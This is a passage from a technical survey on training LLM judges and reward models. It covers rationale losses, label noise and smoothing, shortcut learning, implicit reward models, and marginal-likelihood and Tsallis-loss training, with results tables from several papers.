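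Critic-RM uses no stronger teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average score. The model then either merges the critiques into summaries or ranks them, in which case the best two remain. With the same preference data and base model, the overall scores on RewardBench were as follows:

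| Method | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss, no critiques | 86.4 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 87.3 |
| Ankner and colleagues' method | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM with summarised critiques | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM with ranked critiques | 90.5 |

The critiques also made the scores less dependent on formatting. In the competition mathematics part of RewardBench, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the two mark their final answers differently. When Yu and colleagues gave both the same format, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9% for the model without critiques, but only from 83.7% to 83.0% for Critic-RM with summarised critiques.

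Critic-RM differs from Ankner and colleagues' method in its critiques and filters as well as its schedule, so the table can't show how much the schedule contributed. In a separate test that isolates the schedule's effect better, a constant weight and a reversed schedule (scores first, critiques later) both lowered accuracy, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Adding an epoch of critique training before the final epoch helped, but adding a second gave no further improvement.

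None of these extra epochs used the preference labels, so the tests don't show that a second pass over the labels causes overfitting. Yu and colleagues rely on earlier work for that claim, and Ankner and colleagues' search over training settings only partly supports it. They tried one, two and three epochs, and their 8-billion-parameter model without critiques did best with two. The judge with critiques did best with one, at a fifth of the learning rate, but it had already been trained on critique text before it was trained with both losses, the same order as in Critic-RM.

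Dropping the text loss at the end of training is a mistake if the judge has to write rationales afterward. Chiang and colleagues trained a judge first with cross-entropy on rationales and scores, then with squared error alone. The judge had trouble ending its rationales and often left out the phrase that introduces the score, so the software couldn't locate the score. Critic-RM keeps a tenth of the weight on text even in its last step, which may be enough to prevent this.

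The two research groups disagree about where the second stage should begin. Ankner and colleagues continue from the model that has learned to write critiques. When Chiang and colleagues continued from their first-stage judge instead of the base model, the correlation fell from 0.650 to 0.515. Their first stage may explain the drop, because it had also trained the judge to take scores from GPT-4's rationales, which the second stage then had to undo. Ankner and colleagues' first stage involved no scores. If so, continuing is safe only when the first stage trains purely on text, but neither paper tests this explanation.

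### Text that the judge learns but never writes

A judge can learn from rationales during training without having to write them when it is used. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, trained such a judge for image editing, where it is given an original image, an instruction and the edited result. The reward head computes the score from the model's internal state at a special token placed after the input and before any generated text. During training, a second output layer learns to explain how good the edit is. The judge doesn't use that layer after training, so it scores each image as quickly as an ordinary reward model but gives the user no reasons for the score.

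The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,L_R$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that treats each score as uncertain, and α plays the part of λ. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for 200,000 training examples after seeing the score that each edit had received. Since the reward head never reads an explanation, the text can influence the score only through the parameters that both tasks share. Agand's verdict-first judge learned from its analyses in the same way.

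Yang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with five values of α and tested it on two benchmarks of image judgments.

| Benchmark | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 (chosen) | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward-Bench | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| MMRB2 | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.709 |

Setting α to 0.3 gave about two thirds of the gain on EditReward-Bench. The best value was 0.7 on one benchmark and 0.9 on the other, and at 0.9 the ranking loss gets a tenth of the weight. The researchers averaged over five runs of each test but don't report training the judges more than once, so a developer can't conclude much from differences as small as 0.851 versus 0.847. They also list ten training epochs for both losses together, far more than Yu and colleagues would advise for a reward model.

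To find out what in the text was helping, they replaced the explanations and kept the images, labels and architecture the same.

| Text in training | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|
| None (ranking only) | 0.792 |
| Neutral captions | 0.823 |
| Explanations shuffled among examples | 0.683 |
| Explanations written without seeing the score | 0.840 |
| Explanations written with the score in view | 0.851 |

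The shuffled version uses the same explanations as the full method but no longer matches them to their images. If the benefit came from language modelling itself, for example because any text loss keeps a model from overfitting to the labels, the shuffled version should have shown some of it. Its accuracy was instead 0.109 lower than with ranking alone, so that can't be the source of the benefit.

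The benefit of correct explanations is 0.059, measured against ranking alone. The 0.168 gap between the matched and shuffled versions overstates it, because shuffled text harms the model by training it to report flaws that are not in the image.

Captions account for a little over half of that benefit. They describe both images and the visible change without judging it, so much of the benefit may come from learning to look closely at the images. Explanations that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the score account for about four fifths, and the rest may come from GPT-5 knowing which verdict to justify. GPT-5 itself reaches only 0.755 on this benchmark, so the student is not just copying its judgment.

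Yang and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the model's internal states, which is roughly the number of independent directions the states use. It was 47 with ranking alone, 79 with captions and 92 with explanations. They take this as evidence of richer representations. But captions account for about 70% of the rise in rank and only half of the rise in accuracy, so effective rank is a poor substitute for testing the judge.

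All of this evidence comes from images. An edited image contains much that a single preference label doesn't capture, while a text judge that has already processed the answer word by word may benefit less from describing it.

### Setting the weight between two kinds of loss

Published weights for these objectives do not transfer easily, because the two losses have different units. Converting scores from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale divides every distance by 4 and every squared error by 16, so a $w_S$ of 1 on the old scale corresponds to 16 on the new one.

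The text loss has a similar problem. The formulas in Ankner et al., Chiang et al. and Yang et al. all sum over the rationale's tokens, but much training software averages by default, which divides the loss by the number of tokens. Anyone who copies a weight from one of these papers should check the paper's code to see whether the weight was used with a sum or an average.

Searches for a good weight have either covered a narrow range or found little difference between values. Ankner and colleagues tried only 3/4, 1 and 5/4 for $w_R$. The smaller model did best with 5/4 and the larger one with 3/4. Both values are at the edge of the range, so better ones may lie outside it. Chiang and colleagues varied $w_S$ from 0.2 to 10. A value of 1 worked well, and most of the others still beat the same training without squared error. Yang and colleagues raised α from 0.3 to 0.9, which multiplied the ratio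 of text weight to score weight by 21, but the results on EditReward-Bench stayed within 0.019 of each other.

Changing the text had much larger effects than changing the weight. It changed correlation by 0.094 in Chiang and colleagues' experiments and accuracy by up to 5.60 points in Ankner and colleagues' experiments. A developer with a limited budget should therefore choose the source of the rationales first. A reasonable starting weight is one at which both losses produce gradients of similar size on the shared parameters, measured on a few batches early in training. Runs at a third and three times that weight then show whether it matters enough to search further.

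## Preventing overfitting to binary labels

A judge overfits when it learns things about its training labels that do not hold for new answers. Yes-or-no labels make this easy because each one carries at most one bit of information. A set of 60,000 labels therefore holds at most 7.5 kilobytes, which a model with billions of parameters can memorise.

A judge can also fit the labels without memorising them. With only two possible labels, using any surface feature that is more common in good answers than in bad ones lowers the loss. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs, for example, a judge that looks only at length can reduce its loss from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, and judging length is much easier to learn than checking an argument.

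The loss has no natural stopping point either. The log-odds of a verdict is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other verdict's. If a judge already gets every training label right, doubling all its log-odds lowers the loss without changing any verdict. For example, raising the log-odds of a correct verdict from 5 to 10 lowers its loss from 0.0067 nats to 0.00005.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) uses this property in a proof about reward models in which only the output layer is trained. If that layer can separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling towards zero as training continues. With 1,000 pairs, the model must rank every pair correctly once its average loss is below (ln 2)/1,000, or about 0.0007 nats. After that, the loss falls only because the model becomes more confident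 about pairs it already ranks correctly. Its rankings of new pairs can still improve or worsen.

### Wrong labels and the limit on confidence

Real labels contain errors. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong, and a judge can tell the right verdict for every answer. If it gives the right verdict a probability of $p$, its expected loss on a new label is

$$-0.9 \ln p - 0.1 \ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2.

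| Probability of the right verdict | Log-odds | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 |

A judge that always gives the right verdict a probability of 0.999 has about the same expected loss as a judge that guesses. The gradient balances at 0.9, where each correct label pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.1 and each wrong label pushes them down with a strength of 0.9, so nine correct labels offset one wrong one. A heavier verdict weight multiplies all these pushes equally, so the balance point stays at 0.9.

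The judge can get its training loss below 0.33 by memorising which labels are wrong. A judge whose log-odds go past 2.2 under these conditions is fitting noise, and fitting a wrong label can also change its verdicts on similar answers.

The limit is lower if the errors are unevenly spread. Suppose half the questions have perfect labels and the other half have 20% errors. The average error rate is still 10%, but the ideal judge is certain about the first half and 80% confident about the second, so its expected loss is 0.25. A training loss below 0.33 is therefore a reason to look for memorised errors, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

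Label errors also limit measured accuracy. With 10% random errors in the test labels, a perfect judge scores 90%, and a judge that is right 87.5% of the time scores 80%. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because it would mean the judge can also predict the errors.

### A shortcut that held-out data did not reveal

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained judges to read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that caused the failure. The judges reached almost perfect scores by relying on a shortcut. Their labels are step positions rather than binary verdicts. In a 30-step run, a label can carry up to 4.9 bits, so a shortcut has to be more precise to fit these labels than yes-or-no ones.

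The 311 runs come from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game. Each failure was created by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In 310 of the 311 logs, the faulty step is the last one with written reasoning, so a rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time without using the text's content.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model twice each, computing the loss only on the answer tokens. They tested each judge on tasks it had not trained on. Each of the four judges found 310 or 311 of the 311 errors. They then filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with another model's sentences about the task and left the faulty step unchanged.

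| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning filled in | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% | −97.7, −99.0 |
| 8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% | −35.7, −30.9 |
| 8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |

The added sentences are somewhat distracting in themselves. A simple word-based classifier lost 9.0 points, even though it scores each step separately and so can't use where the reasoning stops. The shortcut therefore explains most, but not all, of the fine-tuned judges' losses. In a control on one judge of each size, Xu and Gao added a filler sentence to every step before the error, without moving the stopping point, and neither judge lost any accuracy.

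The fine-tuned 8B judge still scored higher on the altered logs than it had before training, so it had learned something besides the shortcut. It may have learned to recognize the wording of faulty steps rather than to find errors, since wording was enough for the word-based classifier to pick the right step in all 311 runs on the original logs.

Holding out whole tasks could not expose the shortcut, because the same procedure produced the errors in both the training and test logs. The experiment also doesn't show whether rationales would have helped, since all four judges learned from the answer alone.

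### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits confidence directly. It replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with $1-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, apply it to a judge that reads two answers and gives the verdict "A" or "B" without a rationale. If A is the better answer, the loss is

$$L = -(1-\epsilon)\log p_\theta(A \mid x) - \epsilon \log p_\theta(B \mid x)$$

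Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". With only these two verdicts, $\log p_\theta(A \mid x) = \log\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\log p_\theta(B \mid x) = \log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$. Substituting both gives

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$$

The first term has the form of the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises a large lead for "A". At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when "A" has a probability of 0.9 and $\Delta$ is 2.2, the same values as in the noise example. Above $\Delta = 2.2$, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the lead.

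The link that Wang and colleagues draw between generative and discriminative reward models is looser than the formula suggests. The Bradley–Terry term comes from the choice between two tokens and is present even without smoothing. A true Bradley–Terry model also gives each answer its own score, while here both logits depend on both answers.

With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, smoothing limits the harm from memorising a wrong label, because raising that label's probability above 0.9 increases the loss. But smoothing does not correct wrong labels. If 10% of them are wrong, the same $\epsilon$ lowers the ideal probability of the right verdict from 0.9 to 0.82.

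GRAM first trains the model, without preference labels, to write two answers to each prompt, and then trains it on the verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared their smoothing with ordinary smoothing on a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested it in-distribution on Unified-Feedback, the source of the training data, and out-of-distribution on RewardBench.

| Judge and benchmark | No smoothing | Ordinary smoothing | GRAM's smoothing |
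|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, Unified-Feedback | 68.4% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| GRAM, RewardBench | 82.1% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Second stage only, Unified-Feedback | 65.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Second stage only, RewardBench | 78.8% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

The order is the same in all four rows, which is some evidence that the gains are real, though they are small and reported without error bars. The Unified-Feedback test has 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy there has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

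Wang and colleagues do not explain how the two kinds of smoothing differ. Their formula spreads $\epsilon$ over the verdict tokens alone, while ordinary smoothing usually spreads it over the whole vocabulary, which may be the difference. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so under ordinary smoothing "B" receives less than a millionth of the target probability. The ideal log-odds between "A" and "B" are then about 14 instead of 2.2, which hardly limits the judge's confidence. A developer who turns on label smoothing in standard training software should check which tokens share the $\epsilon$.

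In-distribution accuracy peaked at 71.9% with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, which allows log-odds of up to 4.6, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. Larger values lowered both. The best $\epsilon$ was smaller in distribution, so high confidence seems to do less harm on familiar data.

### Cues in the wording of answers

A language model can also serve as a reward model without a verdict token or a score head. Its reward for an answer is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the answer itself:

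$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO trains this quantity. Razin and colleagues call such a model an implicit reward model and compare it with an explicit one, which has a linear score head. Both start from the same language model and train on the same data with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

They prove that the implicit model cannot rank new tokens in a simplified case where the internal states stay fixed, every answer is a single token, and both models can fit the training data. Training then changes only the output-layer rows for tokens in the training answers, so the implicit model gives any two new tokens the same reward and scores exactly 50%. The explicit model instead scores the internal state, which may be similar for "yes" and "certainly". With enough training, it correctly ranks at least the new pairs that the widest-margin boundary between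 the training answers ranks correctly.

Razin and colleagues found an even starker result in an experiment without the fixed internal states. They trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agree with a statement, such as those ending in "yes" or "sure", over replies ending in "no" or "never", then tested them on new wordings such as "absolutely" and "nope". The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. This is so far below chance that the implicit models' preference must have reversed for the new words. This can happen because raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of another that fits in the same place.

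After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models did better on reworded or translated answers (66.5% versus 60.2%) but worse on mathematics and code (62.1% versus 72.0%).

Razin and colleagues also tested a generative variant that uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. It ranked the reworded replies perfectly, as the explicit models did, and in the larger experiments it was again more robust to rewording than the implicit models. The probability of "Yes" depends on the model's internal state after it has read the answer, so the judge can recognise a familiar meaning even when the wording is new. The result is a reason to avoid scoring answers by their likelihood, but not to avoid verdict tokens. Even so, the explicit models' accuracy fell from 75.2% on ordinary UltraFeedback answers to 66.5% on reworded and translated ones, so any judge needs to be tested on reworded answers.

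### Whether training on rationales prevents overfitting

Some developers keep a rationale loss partly as a regulariser, to stop the model from fitting its labels too closely. This is plausible because a judge can't predict hundreds of words of criticism from the length of an answer, so the parameters shared by the rationale and the verdict have to retain information about the content.

Reasoning judges often did better on unfamiliar questions, but this may be because they also wrote rationales when judging. The image-editing judge is better evidence because it never writes its explanations, although mismatched explanations made it worse.

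Wang and colleagues got mixed results from text losses without rationales. Adding an SFT loss to a reward model with a score head raised RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4% at 8 billion parameters but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.2% at 3 billion. GRAM's first stage helped more, raising the 3-billion-parameter judge's score from 80.2% to 83.6% when GRAM's smoothing was used in both cases. Some of the benefit developers credit to rationales may therefore come from any training on relevant text.

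A rationale loss does not limit the judge's confidence. If the judge can fit every verdict, the verdict loss can still fall towards zero while the rationale loss reaches its own minimum. Writing the rationale first can make overconfidence worse, because the rationale often reveals the verdict.

Rationales can also spread label errors. When a label is wrong, a filter that keeps only the rationales that agree with it will keep those that argue for the wrong verdict. The judge then trains on hundreds of tokens of false criticism instead of one wrong token. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk with a filter that drops an answer unless most of its rationales agree with the label.

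A judge can overfit to the rationales themselves by copying their style and stock phrases. If the teacher begins most of its negative assessments with "However", the judge can learn to settle on a verdict with its first word and write the rest to match. In the machine-written agent logs that Xu and Gao studied, the reasoning at the faulty step begins with "Repetitive loop" in 46 of the 311 runs. Deleting such recurring phrases lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 100% to 98.4%, and its largest weights were on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Removing the obvious stock phrases from a set of rationales may therefore leave most of the signal in place.

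One check is to train a simple word-based classifier on only the first ten words of each rationale. If it predicts the verdict well, the teacher's openings reveal the verdict before any checking. A rationale loss that is much lower on training examples than on held-out rationales by the same teacher suggests that the model has memorised wording.

A developer could test the claim that rationales act as a regulariser by training several verdict-first judges on the same labels, each with a different rationale weight, one of them zero. If the judges stop after the verdict when deployed, the rationales can only have helped through training. A smaller gap between training and held-out verdict loss at the higher rationale weights would support the claim.

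### When to stop training

Early stopping means keeping a version of the judge from before it began to overfit. The verdict loss on held-out data is the measure to watch. In the noise example, a judge whose confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99 keeps the same accuracy, but its held-out verdict loss rises from 0.33 to 0.47, a change that the total loss would hide.

A developer who uses the probability of the verdict as a score should keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out verdict loss. If only the decisions matter, the checkpoint with the best accuracy is a reasonable choice, though it may come later in training. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the developer should measure the verdict loss after rationales that the judge itself generated.

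The verdict and the rationale may reach their lowest held-out losses at different times. If the verdict starts to overfit while the rationales are still improving, stopping then would leave the judge with poor rationales. To avoid this, one can lower the verdict weight or introduce the labels only for the last part of training, as Critic-RM does.

Early stopping doesn't help with shortcuts that also work on the held-out data. The judges that Xu and Gao trained, for example, were almost perfect on their held-out data. Catching such shortcuts requires a second held-out set, either from a different source or with the suspected cue altered.

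The next table lists remedies by symptom. Wang and colleagues tested label smoothing and training on unlabelled answers. Most of the other remedies are practical suggestions.

| Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Held-out verdict loss rises while accuracy stays level | Stop earlier, go through the labels fewer times, or smooth the labels over the verdict tokens only |
| The judge confidently disagrees with a label, and a second look shows the label is wrong | Correct such labels and collect several per answer |
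| Accuracy drops when a cue moves but the error stays in place | Add or edit training examples until the cue no longer predicts the label |
| Accuracy drops on reworded answers | Add reworded copies with the same labels, and do not use the answer's likelihood as its score |
| Accuracy is good on familiar questions and poor on new ones | Train on unlabelled answers first, or add rationales |
| The first words of the rationale predict the verdict | Use several rationales per answer from different writers, or lower the rationale weight |

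Extra labels help most when their errors are independent. If three people each independently get 10% of the labels wrong, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the best log-odds rises from 2.2 to 3.5. If all three prefer long answers, the majority vote will share that bias.

Freezing part of the model is harder to recommend. Wang and colleagues kept the token embeddings of a plain generative judge fixed during training. RewardBench accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell by 2.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, and Unified-Feedback accuracy fell for both.

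## Training when the data contain no reasoning text

Most preference data contain only labels, and training on rationales written by another model has often made judges worse. The judge can instead write its own rationales during training, and the label determines which ones to reinforce. Statisticians call such a rationale a latent variable because it influences the outcome but is missing from the data.

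### The marginal likelihood of the verdict

A judge can write many different rationales about the same answer, and each leads to the correct verdict $v^*$ with some probability. The overall probability of the correct verdict is

$$P = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z)$$

This is the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the marginal loss. The sum has far too many terms to compute. But $P$ is an average over the rationales the judge writes, so a developer can estimate it by sampling a few and averaging the probabilities of the correct verdict. With a one-token verdict, this means appending the verdict question to each rationale and reading the probability of the correct token.

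The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applying this to every term of the sum gives

$$\nabla \log P = \sum_z \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z)}{P}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z, v^* \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the posterior probability of the rationale, meaning how likely the judge is to have written $z$ given that it reached the correct verdict. With $n$ rationales sampled from the judge, the gradient is approximately

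$$\nabla \log P \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big[\nabla \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z_i)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z_i)}{\sum_j p_\theta(v^* \mid x, z_j)}$$

Training reinforces each sampled rationale in proportion to the probability it gives the correct verdict.

The bracket weights the rationale and verdict terms equally, as ordinary SFT does, but over the judge's own samples the gradient of $\log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ averages to zero. If every rationale led to the correct verdict with the same probability, the rationale terms would cancel on average, and training would change only the verdict. Wording that doesn't affect the verdict therefore adds noise but doesn't move the judge in a consistent direction, whereas SFT trains the judge to copy that wording.

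### Four sampled rationales

Suppose the judge writes four rationales about one answer, and they give the correct verdict probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Rationale | Probability of the correct verdict | Weight | Weight minus 0.25 | Verdict loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 1.61 |

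All four weights are positive, so an update based on them would also make the bad rationales more likely, though by less than the good ones. Developers usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the rationale weights. If the baseline is the average weight, 0.25, the update makes the first two rationales more likely and the last two less likely.

The four probabilities average 0.5, so the marginal loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The mean of the four separate verdict losses is higher, at 0.86. The difference comes from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and with the signs reversed

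$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log p_i$$

The two sides are equal only if all the rationales give the correct verdict the same probability.

A single very bad rationale can raise the mean of the separate losses much more than the marginal loss. If the fourth probability drops from 0.2 to 0.001, the marginal loss rises only to 0.80, but the mean of the separate losses rises to 2.18. The mean is low only when nearly every rationale leads to the correct verdict.

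The two losses also train the verdict differently. After the fourth rationale, the mean pushes the correct verdict's logit up with a strength of 0.20 (a quarter of 0.8), compared with 0.08 for the marginal loss. If the fourth rationale supports the wrong verdict, a strong push trains the judge to contradict what it has just written.

### Supervised fine-tuning as an upper bound

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, work out how SFT on annotated rationales relates to the marginal loss. Let $a(z)$ be the distribution from which an annotator draws rationales for an example. Then

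$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim a}\big[-\log p_\theta(z, v^* \mid x)\big] = -\log P + \mathrm{KL}\big(a(z) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x, v^*)\big) + H(a)$$

The left side is the SFT loss. $H(a)$ is the entropy of the annotations, which training can't change. $H(a)$ and the KL divergence are both nonnegative, so the SFT loss is an upper bound on the marginal loss. The gap equals $H(a)$ only when the annotations follow the judge's own posterior, and the two losses then have the same gradient.

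Suppose, for example, that the judge writes each of the four rationales in the table a quarter of the time. If the annotator always supplies the third one, the SFT loss is −ln(0.25 × 0.3), or 2.59. The marginal loss accounts for 0.69, and the other 1.90 is a penalty because the third rationale has a posterior probability of only 0.15. SFT would reduce the penalty by making the third rationale more common, although the judge reaches better verdicts after the first.

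STaR-SFT keeps the judge's own rationales if they reached the correct verdict, and this filter produces the right distribution. The first rationale passes the filter 90% of the time and the fourth 20%, so the proportions among the kept rationales are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The first update on freshly filtered text therefore follows the marginal gradient for each question.

The stored rationales match the judge's posterior only until the judge changes, because its posterior then changes too. Lin and Ie relate this to expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring the hidden variables and fitting the model to them. SFT on fixed rationales does the fitting but never repeats the inference. The bound may also explain why TRACT did better with self-generated rationales than with GPT-4's, since the self-generated ones were probably closer to the judge's posterior.

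### Between likelihood and expected accuracy

With a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $P$ itself, so reinforcement learning maximises expected accuracy, or equivalently minimises $1 - P$. Lin and Ie connect it to the marginal loss through a family of losses based on the Tsallis logarithm, a generalisation of the ordinary logarithm:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - P^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \nabla \ell_q = -P^{-q}\,\nabla P$$

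Here $q$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the data distribution $q$ in earlier formulas. At $q = 0$, the loss is $1 - P$, and as $q$ approaches 1, it becomes $-\log P$. For a single example, all losses in the family have the same gradient direction. They differ in the factor $P^{-q}$, which sets the weight of examples the judge rarely gets right.

| Probability of the correct verdict | Factor at q = 0 | Factor at q = 0.75 | Factor at q = 1 |
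|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.000000001 | 1 | 5.6 million | 1 billion |

A high $q$ helps a model that almost never succeeds at the start of training. Lin and Ie prove that, under a smoothness condition on the gradients, the time to reach a fixed success rate from a small starting probability $p_0$ grows at least as fast as $1/p_0$ at $q = 0$. At $q = 1$, it can grow as slowly as $\log(1/p_0)$. If $p_0$ is one in a million, $1/p_0$ is 1,000,000 and $\log(1/p_0)$ is about 14.

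They tested the family on three question-answering benchmarks, giving the models only questions and answers, without instructions, so the models had to discover even the answer format. Qwen 3 0.6B scored zero on all three at $q = 0$, 0.25 and 0.5, and also with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled output's reward with the average for the same prompt. On FinQA, a benchmark of questions about financial reports, the model's accuracy was 30.5% at $q = 0.75$ and 21.9% at $q = 1$. The 8-billion-parameter version still failed at $q = 0.75$ and needed $q = 0.85$.

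A good prompt can replace much of this amplification. Given task instructions and a more lenient reward, the same small model trained with GRPO reached 30.1% on FinQA, practically the same as the 30.5% reached without prompting.

A low $q$ helps when labels are wrong, because the factor that speeds up learning from hard examples also makes the model fit errors faster. When Lin and Ie replaced 20% of the FinQA training answers with wrong ones, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6% at $q = 1$ but only from 30.5% to 29.6% at $q = 0.75$. Each result with wrong answers comes from a single run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

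None of these experiments trained a judge, which starts from a very different position. If a judge has two possible verdicts and follows the output format, $P$ is usually around 0.5 before training, where the factor at $q = 1$ is only twice the factor at $q = 0$. The choice of $q$ then matters mainly for examples whose labels the judge confidently rejects. These include the hardest examples but also many of the mislabeled ones, so label quality is probably a better guide to choosing $q$ for a judge than the speed of early learning.

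The choice of $q$ also affects what the verdict probability means. If 60% of people prefer answer A, the ideal judge at $q = 1$ gives A a probability of 0.60. Lin and Ie derive a formula that puts the ideal probability at 0.63 for $q = 0.75$ and 0.69 for $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0$ it is 1, because always choosing the majority's answer maximises expected accuracy. A value of $q$ at or near 1 therefore suits developers who want probabilities that reflect human disagreement.

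Filtered SFT involves the same choice, but less visibly. Suppose the judge succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts on one question and 2 of 20 on another. Training on all 18 successes with equal weight gives the first question eight times the influence of the second, which corresponds to $q = 0$. Averaging the loss within each question first gives both equal influence, which corresponds to $q = 1$.

### Preferences between separately scored answers

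The marginal likelihood applies directly to a judge that reads two answers together and writes "A" or "B", but not to one that assesses each answer alone and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. This is because a preference label shows which answer should score higher, but not whether the correct verdict on either answer is "Yes".

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, derive a loss for this case. The method, BTPO for short, first circulated in October 2025 as Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning. Let $P_c$ be the probability of "Yes" for the chosen answer, averaged over the judge's rationales, and $P_r$ the same average for the rejected answer. The probability of the human preference is

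$$p(y_c \succ y_r) = \frac{P_c}{P_c + P_r}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log P$ as the score. Both $P_c$ and $P_r$ are expectations over rationales, so the result is a ratio of expectations, which differs from the average of the ratios. If two rationales about the chosen answer give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and two about the rejected answer both give 0.5, then $P_c$ and $P_r$ are both 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5. Computing the ratio for each pair of rationales and then averaging gives 0.40.

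Jensen's inequality doesn't give a usable bound here either. The log-likelihood is $\log P_c - \log(P_c + P_r)$. Averaging logarithms gives a lower bound on each logarithm, but subtracting the second turns its lower bound into an upper bound, so the combined expression is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log-likelihood.

Feng and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient of the loss directly:

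$$\nabla L = -\frac{P_r}{P_c + P_r}\big(\nabla \log P_c - \nabla \log P_r\big)$$

The fraction, called the misalignment weight, is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong preference. If $P_c$ is 0.5, the weight is 0.375 when $P_r$ is 0.3 and 0.09 when $P_r$ is 0.05, so pairs that the judge already ranks well have little influence. The gradient of an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has the same factor.

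Expanding $\nabla \log P_c$ and $\nabla \log P_r$ over the sampled rationales as before introduces a second set of weights. For each answer, the rationale most favourable to "Yes" gets the strongest update, which reinforces it if the answer was chosen and suppresses it if the answer was rejected.

The paper's formula for estimating the misalignment weight has $P_c$ in the numerator, which contradicts its derivation. Implementations should use $P_r$ instead, because $P_c$ would give the largest weights to the pairs that the judge ranks best.

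For each answer, the judge writes four rationales of up to 1,000 tokens, and training updates the judge with the GRPO formula, using the rationale weights as rewards. Standard GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. Nearly equal rationale weights, such as 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, would therefore produce updates about as strong as clearly different weights would, so in practice the method doesn't exactly follow the gradient that Feng and colleagues derive.

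They tested it on three sets of preference pairs. The accuracies below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

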